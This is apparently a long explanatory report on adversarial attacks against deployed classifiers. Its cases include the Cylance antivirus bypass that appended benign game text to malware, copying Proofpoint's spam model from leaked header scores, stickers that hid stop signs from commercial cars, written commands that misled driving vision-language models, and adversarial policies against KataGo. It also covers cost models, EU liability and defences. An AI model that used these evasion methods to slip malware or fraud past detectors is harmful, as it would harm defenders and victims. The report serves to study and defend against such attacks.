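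Suppose a simple filter adds up points and blocks any program with a total above 0. A malicious program gets 6 points for suspicious features that it needs to work. Each piece of text typical of harmless software subtracts 0.2 points. The attacker keeps the suspicious features and adds 31 pieces of such text, which lowers the total to −0.2, so the filter lets the program through. Each addition can have a small effect, like each pixel change in an altered photograph.

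### Cylance and the video game

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published an attack of this kind on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that classifies programs with a neural network. They had found that the product was strongly biased towards a certain video game, which they did not name. Adding text from the game's program to malware made the product rate the malware as much more benign. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* reports that a malicious version of the program Mimikatz scored −852 before the change and +999 after it, on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign).

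SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the bypass worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The analysis, attack and blog post together took about a week.

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, put the bypass's reported success rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests at 50%. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. If an attacker prepared three malicious files and each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 87.5% of the time.

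Ashkenazy and Zini chose Cylance partly because its product was easy to download. They had also tried to get a product from its competitor CrowdStrike, which was harder. They studied the Cylance product's code and logs, along with the company's patent filings and public talks.

The network may not have learned to favour the game by itself. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps because the filter kept blocking them. If so, their fix for a false reject created a false accept. The CERT Coordination Center also mentions the trusted list and calls some of the design choices behind it uncommon, but it considers the reliance on a few specific details a common weakness of machine learning.

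Cylance began distributing a fix on 21 July, three days after Skylight published the attack. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the attack as a "universal bypass", because it affected only one component of the product and only in certain circumstances.

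CERT expected the fix to stop the particular text that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder, but it thought the remaining features would almost certainly give attackers enough freedom to evade detection. It inferred this partly from face recognition and computer vision, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files restricts attackers more than in those fields. The winners of the 2020 malware contest later got all 50 altered programs past every detector, which is some evidence that file structure does not restrict attackers much.

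All three accounts describe tests by researchers. None of them reports that criminals used the method before Cylance fixed it.

### Scores in the email headers

Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked an email filter without having a copy of it. Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote its filter's scores into message headers. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides code that uses a collection of scored messages to train a copy of the model. An attacker can study the copy to learn what gets a good score, then write emails accordingly. Other researchers had also trained substitute models to attack hosted image classifiers.

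The attack is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (NIST, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020). Such entries usually describe programming errors, but here the filter worked as designed, and the flaw was that outsiders could see its scores.

A filter's scores should normally stay with the company that receives the mail. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the scores could leak when a message went to a nonexistent address and another mail server returned it to the sender with the scores still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to set up their systems to prevent this, and told them they could also remove the scores from the headers.

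Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied model detects spam and plays no part in blocking malware. The copied score was an intermediate value that the product does not use directly to block anything. Proofpoint also updates its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also use a newer engine that adjusts its scoring to each recipient in real time.

A company has an interest in rating its own flaws as minor, but these are good reasons to doubt that the copy would have been useful for long. It could still have been of some use, because the underlying model may change little even if the rules are updated every five minutes, and an email with a favourable spam score faces one fewer obstacle. Neither Proofpoint nor NIST describes anyone using the method to deliver malicious mail. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found in a detector's logs required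 only ordinary image editing.

### Malware that every product missed

Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, to collect malware that had evaded detectors in practice. Their "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that none of these products detected at first. In another scan at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products recognised each file as malware.

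The researchers then tested a classifier on three groups of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. The first group was ordinary recent malware, the second was malware from families that did not appear in the training data, and the third was the challenge set.

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of all files | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
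| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | not reported | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a random malicious file gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one. PR AUC summarises what share of the filter's alarms are correct as the threshold varies, so it depends on how common malware is in the test. Random guessing would give a PR AUC of about 0.5 on the ordinary malware but 0.02 on the challenge set.

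The drop in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difference between the ordinary malware and the challenge set, because malware is 25 times rarer in the second test. ROC AUC does not depend on how rare malware is. It shows that the classifier ranks a harmless file as more suspicious than a malicious one in 0.3% of pairs with ordinary malware and 4.6% with the challenge set, about 15 times as often. Malware was even rarer in the test on new families, yet the classifier did much better there, so the challenge files seem to be hard for some reason other than being new to it.

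These results come from a classifier made of decision trees, not a neural network. They also don't show how the attackers made their files. Antivirus products combine learned models with fixed rules and lists of known threats, so a file that evaded all of them may not have exploited a decision boundary. The challenge set doesn't show how often malware goes undetected either, because Joyce and colleagues collected as many such files as they could.

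The labels may miss the most successful malware. Joyce and colleagues treated a file as harmless if no product detected it in the later scan. A malicious file that still evaded every product would be labelled harmless, and a classifier that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong.

Filters handle so many files that even ordinary malware is a problem. With a threshold that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless files, the classifier caught 94.48% of the malware, so about one malicious file in 18 got through. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false alarm rate below 0.1%, which would let more malware through.

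### Inside the victim's network

A network intrusion detector looks for attacks in the traffic on an organisation's network. Unlike Cylance's product, it runs where the attacker usually can't inspect it, and it reports to the security staff. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* gives several reasons, besides this lack of access and feedback, why computed attacks on such detectors are difficult.

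The detector classifies traffic by features it calculates, such as the length of the longest packet or the duration of a connection. An attacker can change these features only by changing the packets, and usually does not know which features the detector uses. Many features also depend on one another. For example, an attacker cannot make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Other features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker does not control.

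The altered traffic also has to reach its target and do damage. If a packet's header gives the wrong length, the receiving computer discards the packet. If the attacker changes the content, the packet may arrive but do no damage. Most published attacks avoid these problems by changing the list of features directly, which a real attacker cannot do.

The review found three approaches that it considers more practical, and it sees a drawback in each:

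| Approach | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Adding random data to packets without any feedback | The traffic may become easier to detect |
| Guessing the detector's reactions from response times and processor load | These signs are unreliable, and the attacker needs access for a long time |
| Training a substitute model | The example in the review assumes access to half of the target's training data |

Another obstacle is that a detector may change while the attacker prepares. Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy built three detectors and retrained them every day. They gave the attacker full access to the models and let him change the features directly. Attacks calculated for the current version reduced accuracy substantially. But when the attacks used gradients from the day before, all three retrained detectors were back above 90% accuracy, although the new training data contained no adversarial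 examples.

This result is surprising, since adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained models. The retraining test covered only three days of traffic from a single 2018 dataset with known labelling errors, and elShehaby and Matrawy conclude only that retraining "might" reduce the effect. In their other draft, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, they also doubt that real attackers could compute such attacks, but this is not independent support.

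The case against computed attacks on intrusion detectors is nevertheless strong, because the other obstacles do not depend on retraining.

### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker can try to fool a car's camera by altering objects along the road, since he cannot edit the image itself. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network trained on road signs classified it as a speed limit sign. The result became a standard example of how adversarial attacks might cause accidents, although the stickers were tested on a research network rather than a car that people could buy.

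In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four commercial cars. They borrowed or rented the cars, which were 2023 and 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they named five models (from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai) without revealing which four they tested.

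Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a network, including Eykholt and colleagues' RP2. All three had worked on networks other than the ones used to calculate the patterns, with success rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks. On the networks used for the calculation, their versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and their version of SIB did better. The failures that followed are therefore unlikely to be due to poor reconstruction.

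For each method, they calculated patterns on two open networks and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They drove past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, on sunny afternoons, and repeated each test three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The table shows the results for the six patterns they tried on each combination of car and sign, and whether the car kept a sign in memory after it was out of sight.

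| Car | Sign | Patterns that worked | Remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 set-ups worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both targeted C2's recognition of stop signs and worked in all three runs. One used RP2, the weakest of the three methods in the earlier tests. FTE had originally fooled an unidentified commercial car but failed on all four cars in this study. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to C2's manufacturer.

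Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. The tested cars may also represent less of the market than Wang and colleagues suggest. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure includes every sale by the five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

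### A car that remembers

To test a car's memory, Wang and colleagues parked it, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Every time, cars C2, C3 and C4 treated the sign as present until they had passed its position.

This makes it much harder to hide a sign. The pattern has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, because a single success is enough for the car to remember it. For a fake sign, the same memory helps the attacker, who needs the car to recognise it only once. If an attack works with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, the chances of success are

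$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With ten such moments, the difference is large:

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

The moments are not actually independent, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, but the same principle applies. Earlier researchers had usually reported the average success over many frames or distances. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of published attacks to allow for memory, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full access to the network.

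However, memory does not explain the differences between the four cars. C1 had no such memory and still recognised the stop sign in every attack, while C2 remembered signs and was the only car that the attacks fooled. Memory may still be a major factor, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but the cars' networks may also have differed too much from the open networks used to calculate the patterns for the attacks to work.

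The slow driving may also have helped the cars recognise the signs. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, but at 25 mph it takes less than 5 seconds. A faster car has fewer opportunities to recognise the sign, so a hiding attack might work better on a real street.

The tests on the four cars did not include fake signs, which should be the easier attack on a car with a memory. Wang and colleagues found only two earlier studies that tested fake or hidden signs on a commercial car, and each used a single model. One of these, from 2024, tried fake signs on a Tesla.

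In these tests, an attack succeeded if a symbol was missing from a display. An attentive driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it. The danger is greater if the driver relies on the display, or if the car automatically brakes or changes speed in response to signs.

### Written commands and traffic cones

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can read the words on a sign as well as recognise its shape. In laboratory tests in 2025, written commands placed in the scene changed the driving decisions of such models. The model may read the words correctly but wrongly treat them as an instruction, although anybody could have put up the sign. An attacker therefore needs only a suitable sentence rather than an unusual pattern, and a passer-by might take the sign for a joke or an advertisement. These results do not show how a complete car would react, since it may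 have other sensors and fixed rules that override the model.

The best-known attack on self-driving cars in real traffic was even simpler. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who objected to robotaxis immobilised them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This required no knowledge of the software and, like the tricks children tried on age checks, was easy to test and pass on.

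Putting a cone on the bonnet was an exploit in the broad sense, but it is not clear that any classifier made a mistake. There was a cone in front of the windscreen, and stopping for an unexpected object is usually sensible. The designers had presumably not planned for a cone that moved with the car. Perfect cone recognition would not have solved this, but a rule for handling a cone on the bonnet might have.

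Stopping is also the safest mistake a car can make, although a stationary robotaxi can block a street. A hidden stop sign could lead to a collision at a junction, and a fake one could make a car brake suddenly in front of other traffic. Wang and colleagues describe these outcomes as potential hazards, not as events that have happened. Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any crash or injury to a deliberate attack on a car's image recognition. Such a case could go unrecognised, because police would probably blame the driver for missing a stop sign and might not ask what the car had displayed.

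## What have these exploits cost, and who has paid?

Very few of the cases described so far include a financial figure, and none of those figures is a confirmed loss from a deliberately exploited classifier. The best-documented harm was to innocent people who were jailed because of errors that nobody had deliberately caused. An exploit can still do far more harm than a random error, because whoever finds it can use it repeatedly and tell others.

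### What happens when a trick spreads

Suppose a company does $N$ identity checks a year. A share $f$ of them are fraudulent, a share $s$ of the fraudulent ones succeed, and each success costs $c$ on average. The yearly loss is

$$\text{loss} = N \times f \times s \times c.$$

If a company runs 1 million checks a year, 0.5% of them are fraudulent attempts, and 2% of those attempts succeed at a cost of $5,000 each, the company loses $500,000 a year. In this example, the success rate then rises to 40% after somebody finds a way past the check and posts it in a chat group. The last row of the table assumes that the check also wrongly rejects 1% of honest customers.

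| | Before | With the shared exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent attempts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Successful frauds | 100 | 2,000 |
| Loss | $500,000 | $10 million |
| False accepts, as a share of all checks | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The loss is 20 times as large, but overall accuracy falls only slightly. A manager who tracked only accuracy might blame the drop on a new phone model or a dark winter.

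The exploit would probably also attract more fraudsters. If each attempt costs a fraudster $150 in stolen documents and time, he loses money at a 2% success rate, because an attempt brings in only $100 on average. At a 40% success rate, an attempt brings in $2,000. If attempts doubled as a result, the company would lose $20 million a year.

The loss also depends on how long the exploit lasts. At 5,000 attempts a year, it costs the company an extra $26,000 a day. That would add up to about $78,000 if a fix arrived after three days, as it did at Cylance, and $2.3 million if it took 90 days. The company has to notice the exploit before it can fix it, and fraudsters, unlike researchers, have no reason to announce what they have found.

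### Costs that are not stolen money

A company that discovers the exploit may raise its threshold. Suppose this halves the exploit's success rate to 20% and saves $5 million a year, but triples the false rejects to 3% of honest customers. Another 19,900 people then have to prove their identity some other way. If each costs the company $50 in staff time and lost business, the total is about $1 million, and the company still saves about $4 million. If each also spends 20 minutes on the extra check, customers lose about 6,600 hours, which do not appear in the company's accounts. The extra check can also carry risks, such as a leak of identity documents.

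False alarms take up staff and police time and can frighten or endanger the person who set them off. Repairs cost money even if nobody has stolen anything, as at Cylance. An operator may also have to withdraw a system, as Rite Aid would have to under its settlement.

Someone jailed because of a false match may never have dealt with the system's operator. A shop can weigh expected thefts against the price of a better system, but it has less reason to consider the harm to a stranger unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

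### The documented amounts

The table lists the main amounts on record. It also includes time in custody, because settlement payments are a poor measure of what the arrested people lost.

| Case | Amount | Source | Certainty | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai invoice fraud | Fake invoices for 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) | Prosecutors, via the South China Morning Post | Official figure for the invoices; actual loss unknown | Probably taxpayers, through unpaid tax |
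| Robert Williams, Detroit | $300,000 settlement | White | High | The city, so probably taxpayers |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | $200,000 settlement | AI Incident Database | Fairly high | The sheriff's office, so probably taxpayers |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis | 16 months in jail | Online News Association | Fairly high | A bystander |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo | More than five months in custody; home, car and belongings | Her lawsuit and Biometric Update | Custody fairly high; other losses not tested in court | A bystander |

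Only the Shanghai case involved a deliberate attack. The two settlements total $500,000, but no attacker caused the errors that led to them. They are also a poor measure of the harm, because a settlement reflects what both sides expected from a trial.

Several well-known exploits, such as the video calls in Murcia, are left out here because they have no published cost. The children who got past age checks stole nothing, and nobody has measured the harm from what they then saw or whom they met. Researchers carried out the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint.

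### Why losses are hard to trace

Incident databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed, recognised as an AI failure and reported. Databases and papers also copy cases from one another, which can make a claim look better supported than it is. The $77 million attributed to the Shanghai fraud is an example.

Fraud statistics usually record the type of fraud, such as an account opened under a false name, rather than which part of the check failed. If an applicant passes a document check, a liveness check and a face match with good scores, then takes out a loan and disappears, the bank may not realise that he used a false identity. Suppose the invented company recognises only half of its 2,000 successful frauds and records the rest as unpaid debts. Its books would show $5 million in fraud and $5 million in bad debt, with no mention of the classifier.

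Even a complete investigation would leave it unclear how much of the loss the exploit caused. The company was already losing $500,000 a year, so at most $9.5 million of the new total is due to the exploit. The amount is lower if some of the fraudsters would have found another way in without it. Publishing the findings would also show more people how to use the exploit.

Security staff have also had difficulty estimating such losses in advance. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the usual tools list each computer's software and permissions but not what its programs are for. These tools cannot distinguish a model's training data from an ordinary file, although changing the training data could alter every later decision the model makes. The researchers proposed a severity score for attacks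 on machine learning, based on rankings by security experts. The score can help a company set priorities, but it reflects opinions about possible attacks and does not measure actual losses.

### Is a robust model worth the money?

One response to exploits is to train a robust model, which an attacker cannot easily push towards the answer he wants. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (first version 2023, final version 2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not do this yet. They estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they give up weak cues that are useful on average but an attacker could fake.

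Their cost model compares an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one of accuracy $A - z$. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Leaving out the price of training, the two models cost the same when

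$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = (1-A+z)\bigl[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\bigr].$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest drop in accuracy that a company should accept:

$$z = \frac{A\,c_a\,p}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, a robust model breaks even at an accuracy of $z = Ap$, where $A$ is the original model's accuracy and $p$ is the share of inputs that aren't attacks. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and 1% of whose inputs are attacks. A robust replacement would have to be at least 94.05% accurate, less than one percentage point below the original. The cost of training makes the robust model even harder to justify.

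However, the two kinds of error often don't cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this themselves, and say that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude if a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts. The invented company loses $5,000 to a successful fraud and $50 to a false reject, and its model is 99% accurate on honest customers. If we count its successful frauds as the attacks, the formula gives:

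| Situation | Share of attacks | Largest acceptable drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exploit | 0.01% | 1.0 percentage point |
| With the exploit | 0.2% | 16.5 percentage points |
| With the exploit, if both errors cost the same | 0.2% | 0.2 percentage points |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the cost ratio and on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues chose typical values for both, such as "low" or "medium", by judgement rather than measurement.

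#### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff and colleagues supported their view that attacks are rare by examining cases that others had called real or practical. They took the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, left out any that lacked a second detailed source or relied only on human effort, and added some well-known research, which gave them eight cases. They checked these for six reasons to doubt the danger: the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal; the attack would not achieve what a real attacker wanted; ordinary security measures would mostly stop it; it was purely academic; academics simulated a real situation without malice; or outsiders reported the weakness to the company, which dealt with it.

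| Case | Reasons for doubt | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware filter | Reported by outsiders | A robust model, one of the few workable options |
| Copying a translation model | Academic; simulated; goal not achieved | None needed |
| Leaked code and training data of a face recognition service | Reported by outsiders | Store the original data offline; reveal only "match" or "no match"; make the model more robust |
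| Printed patch on a hat, to avoid recognition | Academic; easier way; goal not achieved | Vary the threshold, or have a person crop out the patch |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Goal not achieved; reported by outsiders | None needed, because other layers still worked |
| Shanghai invoice fraud | Ordinary measures would mostly stop it | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key |
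| Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None | None needed |
| Sound that fools speaker recognition | Academic; ordinary measures would mostly stop it; goal not achieved | Accept calls only from registered devices |

Of the eight cases, only the Shanghai fraud has a documented sum, although Raff and colleagues describe the sum as money obtained by invoicing the government rather than as the value of invoices issued to clients.

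They advise companies to make attacks harder. A company can require a credit card to use the classifier, add rules written by people, or retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. It can also have people carefully review a random sample of decisions, which limits how common undetected attacks can be, but the sample has to be large. If 0.2% of the invented company's checks are successful frauds, a random sample of 1,000 has a 14% chance of containing none. With 3,000, the chance falls to about 0.2%, though the reviewers must still recognise a fraud when they see one.

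Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models, in addition to a risk assessment and these other measures, for three kinds of organisation: those that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks; those that supply models to other companies; and governments and their suppliers. They expect computed attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers as companies improve the rest of their security.

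#### How the advice has held up

Most of the later cases support the advice to look beyond the model. Training a face matcher to resist small pixel changes would not have stopped the man in Murcia, whom police traced by other means. An age check that accepts a video-game character needs a better liveness check more than a better estimate of the character's age. The ability to remember signs, which may have protected some commercial cars, is also a feature of the whole system rather than of the network.

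But the paper's title is misleading for many of the systems in these cases, including those of banks, tax offices, police forces and companies whose classifiers run in other companies' products. The survey also left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as a child drawing a moustache on their face. It therefore underestimates how often people exploit classifiers, even if the excluded cases would have strengthened the argument that computed attacks are not the main problem.

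Making a model more robust can also be much cheaper than Raff and colleagues assume. Sarridis and colleagues made age-estimation networks much harder to fool by retraining only a small final layer. But they did not report how many adults the retrained networks would reject. Those rejections are part of $z$ in the cost model, so we can't tell whether the repair would be worth it for an age-check company.

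The share of computed attacks may rise too, now that AI agents can do some of the work. If agents make deployed systems cheaper to attack, a robust model could become worthwhile for companies that don't need one today.

### Who is liable?

In Detroit and Jefferson Parish, the public bodies that acted on a match agreed to pay. European Union law also places duties on the companies that make such systems, but its strictest rules don't cover many of the systems that fraudsters and children try to fool.

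Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime, and their instructions to state how accurate they are (European Commission, *Article 15*). The systems must also withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. The article mentions adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but it requires measures against them only "where appropriate" and sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

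These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a change that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts or toys.

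Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage repairs, because a company that redesigns its classifier to stop an exploit might then have to meet all the new requirements. The effect depends largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change.

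The AI Act's high-risk category also excludes biometric verification, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account and opening the door of a home. The tenant's lock would therefore not have to comply with Article 15, but a system that the police used to search a database for the burglar filmed in her hallway would. Age estimation also appears to be outside the high-risk category, because the Commission does not regard age as a sensitive characteristic.

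The Act's stated reason is that verification probably has only a minor impact on fundamental rights, compared with systems that can identify many people without their involvement. That is plausible for a customer who holds up her own phone, but less convincing for someone whose face and name a fraudster uses, since she isn't involved in the check.

Victims may also be able to claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and the loss of private data. The list does not include purely financial loss or time spent in jail, so victims would have to seek compensation for those under other laws.

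Suppose a burglar opens the tenant's lock with a printed pattern and injures her. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) would strengthen her case against the maker. Judges should consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, she need only show that the lock was probably defective, without explaining how the network works. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, but not if it supplied one and she neglected to install it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

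The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence would be hard to make for printed patterns in general, since researchers have published such attacks for a decade, but it might work for a new kind of attack.

The invented company could not use these rules to recover its $10 million, because they compensate only individuals and do not cover purely financial loss. It would have to rely on its contract with the identity-check supplier or on other national law.

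## What protects a system whose classifier can be fooled?

An operator can change the network to make it harder to fool, or add checks around it so that fooling the network is not enough. Changes to the network have mostly worked against attacks the engineers already knew about. Extra checks can stop attacks that no retraining would affect, such as a video fed into the system in place of the camera's feed, but most also turn away some honest users.

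### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, the most common repair, engineers attack their own network while they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the network's numbers $\theta$ to reduce the error $J$ on each training picture $x$ with correct class $y$. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within a fixed limit $\epsilon$ per pixel:

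$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr].$$

The inner part is the attack, a search for the change $\delta$ that raises the error most. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so a program approximates it with several small gradient-sign steps. The outer part then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average error on the altered images, and the program attacks the adjusted network again. With ten attack steps per image, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Nguyen and colleagues' retraining on fooling images applied the same idea much more slowly, because it generated new attacks only after each network had finished training.

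The leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures they still classify correctly after a standard set of attacks has altered them. One of its tests uses small photographs in ten classes and lets the attacks change each colour value by up to 8/255. In a 2024 copy of the table on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the best network had a robust accuracy of 71.07% and classified 93.27% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The best ordinary networks get about 99% of the unaltered ones right, so robustness lowered accuracy on them by about six percentage points. Training the robust network also required 50 million extra synthetic images. Newer networks score somewhat higher.

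An ordinary network would classify almost none of the altered photographs correctly, so 71% is a large improvement. But a persistent attacker could still often succeed. If four different photographs each have an independent 29% chance of producing an error, at least one will work about 75% of the time. The true robust accuracy may also be lower than 71%, because somebody could find a better attack than those in the standard set.

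A more serious limitation for deployed systems is that the training covers only small changes to each pixel. Printed glasses, a wig or a video-game character change pixels by far more. Engineers can train against those too, as Sarridis and colleagues did with drawn-on stubble, but only if they anticipate them.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the most common class wins with a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class with at most $p_B$. Then no change to the picture smaller than the certified radius

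$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can alter the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

The two-class case illustrates why this works. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, its centre must be 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and the attacker has to move it that far before the vote changes.

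Suppose the tenant's lock adds noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range and classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a stranger's picture as "someone else". The certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. If the stranger spreads his change evenly over all 40,000 pixels, the guarantee holds up to about 0.7 brightness levels per pixel. If he changes only the 6% of the picture that printed glasses cover, it holds up to about three levels per pixel. Real printed glasses change those pixels far more, so the guarantee would not cover them.

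More noise increases the radius for the same vote, but it also makes the tenant harder to recognise. The software can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so it may have to run the network hundreds or thousands of times per picture. A certified answer can still be wrong. If a card of static is deep inside the region for "tenant", its noisy copies will probably be there too, and the software could certify a false accept.

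### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. The simplest rule is to reject answers with low confidence scores, which helps with blurred or ambiguous pictures but fails against fooling images, because many of them score 99.99%. AlexNet's median confidence on ordinary test photographs was only 60.3%, so a 99% threshold would have rejected more than half of them and still accepted those fooling images.

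Measuring how familiar an input is makes more sense. For example, the lock could store the embeddings of its training pictures and refuse any picture whose embedding is further from the nearest stored one than 99% of ordinary pictures' embeddings are. The lock might then refuse a card of static despite its high score. It would also refuse about 1% of the tenant's genuine pictures.

An attacker who knows about this rule can search for a picture that both scores high and is close to the stored embeddings. This is harder than getting a high score alone, but the familiarity test depends on what the network has learned and may miss some unfamiliar pictures. The test also does little against the methods fraudsters have used in practice, because a stolen photograph or an animated video shows a familiar kind of face.

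Abstaining is useful only if the system can do something else. A bank can ask an applicant to visit a branch, but a car whose classifier abstains on a road sign can do little except slow down.

### What happened when people patched KataGo

The best record of repeated patches and new attacks comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches through possible future moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

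Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. They could not see KataGo's internal numbers but could query its network as often as they liked. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

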